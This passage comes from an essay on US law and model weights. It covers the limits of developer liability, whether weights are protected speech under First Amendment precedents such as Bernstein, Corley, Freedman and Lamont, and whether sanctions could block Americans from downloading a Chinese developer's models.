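The victim would also have to identify the model, which investigators often cannot do. Even when they can, a small developer may be unable to pay. If it has $5 million and its model contributes to $500 million of losses, it can lose at most $5 million, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. A duty to take specific precautions before release would avoid some of these problems, because a regulator could enforce it without waiting for a crime. It would also give developers a clearer standard than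 unpredictable lawsuits do.

### Are model weights speech?

Any American law requiring permission to publish weights is likely to face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that any licensing system should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Researchers publish weights so that others can study a model and build on it, much as Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program. But the judges who sided with Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. A court might therefore treat weights as a working part of a machine, like the "purely functional code" that the Third Circuit left unprotected in the gun-file case. A developer who releases weights with a research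 paper would have a better argument than Defense Distributed did, because the developer could point to an expressive use.

Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it conveyed. A law aimed at function must still serve a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Under that standard, a limit on models that had failed a test for biological weapons would be easier to defend than a ban on every large open model.

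Licensing could also let officials suppress a publication by failing to decide on it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. If courts applied the same rules to model weights, a safety review could not go on indefinitely.

Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in Beijing, but a ban on Chinese models could violate Americans' right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The 1977 law that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash might also limit sanctions, because it does not let the president block "informational materials" from abroad. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption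 in 2020 when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok. If weights count as informational materials, the Treasury could freeze Moonshot's money in the United States but could not use that law to stop Americans from downloading its models.
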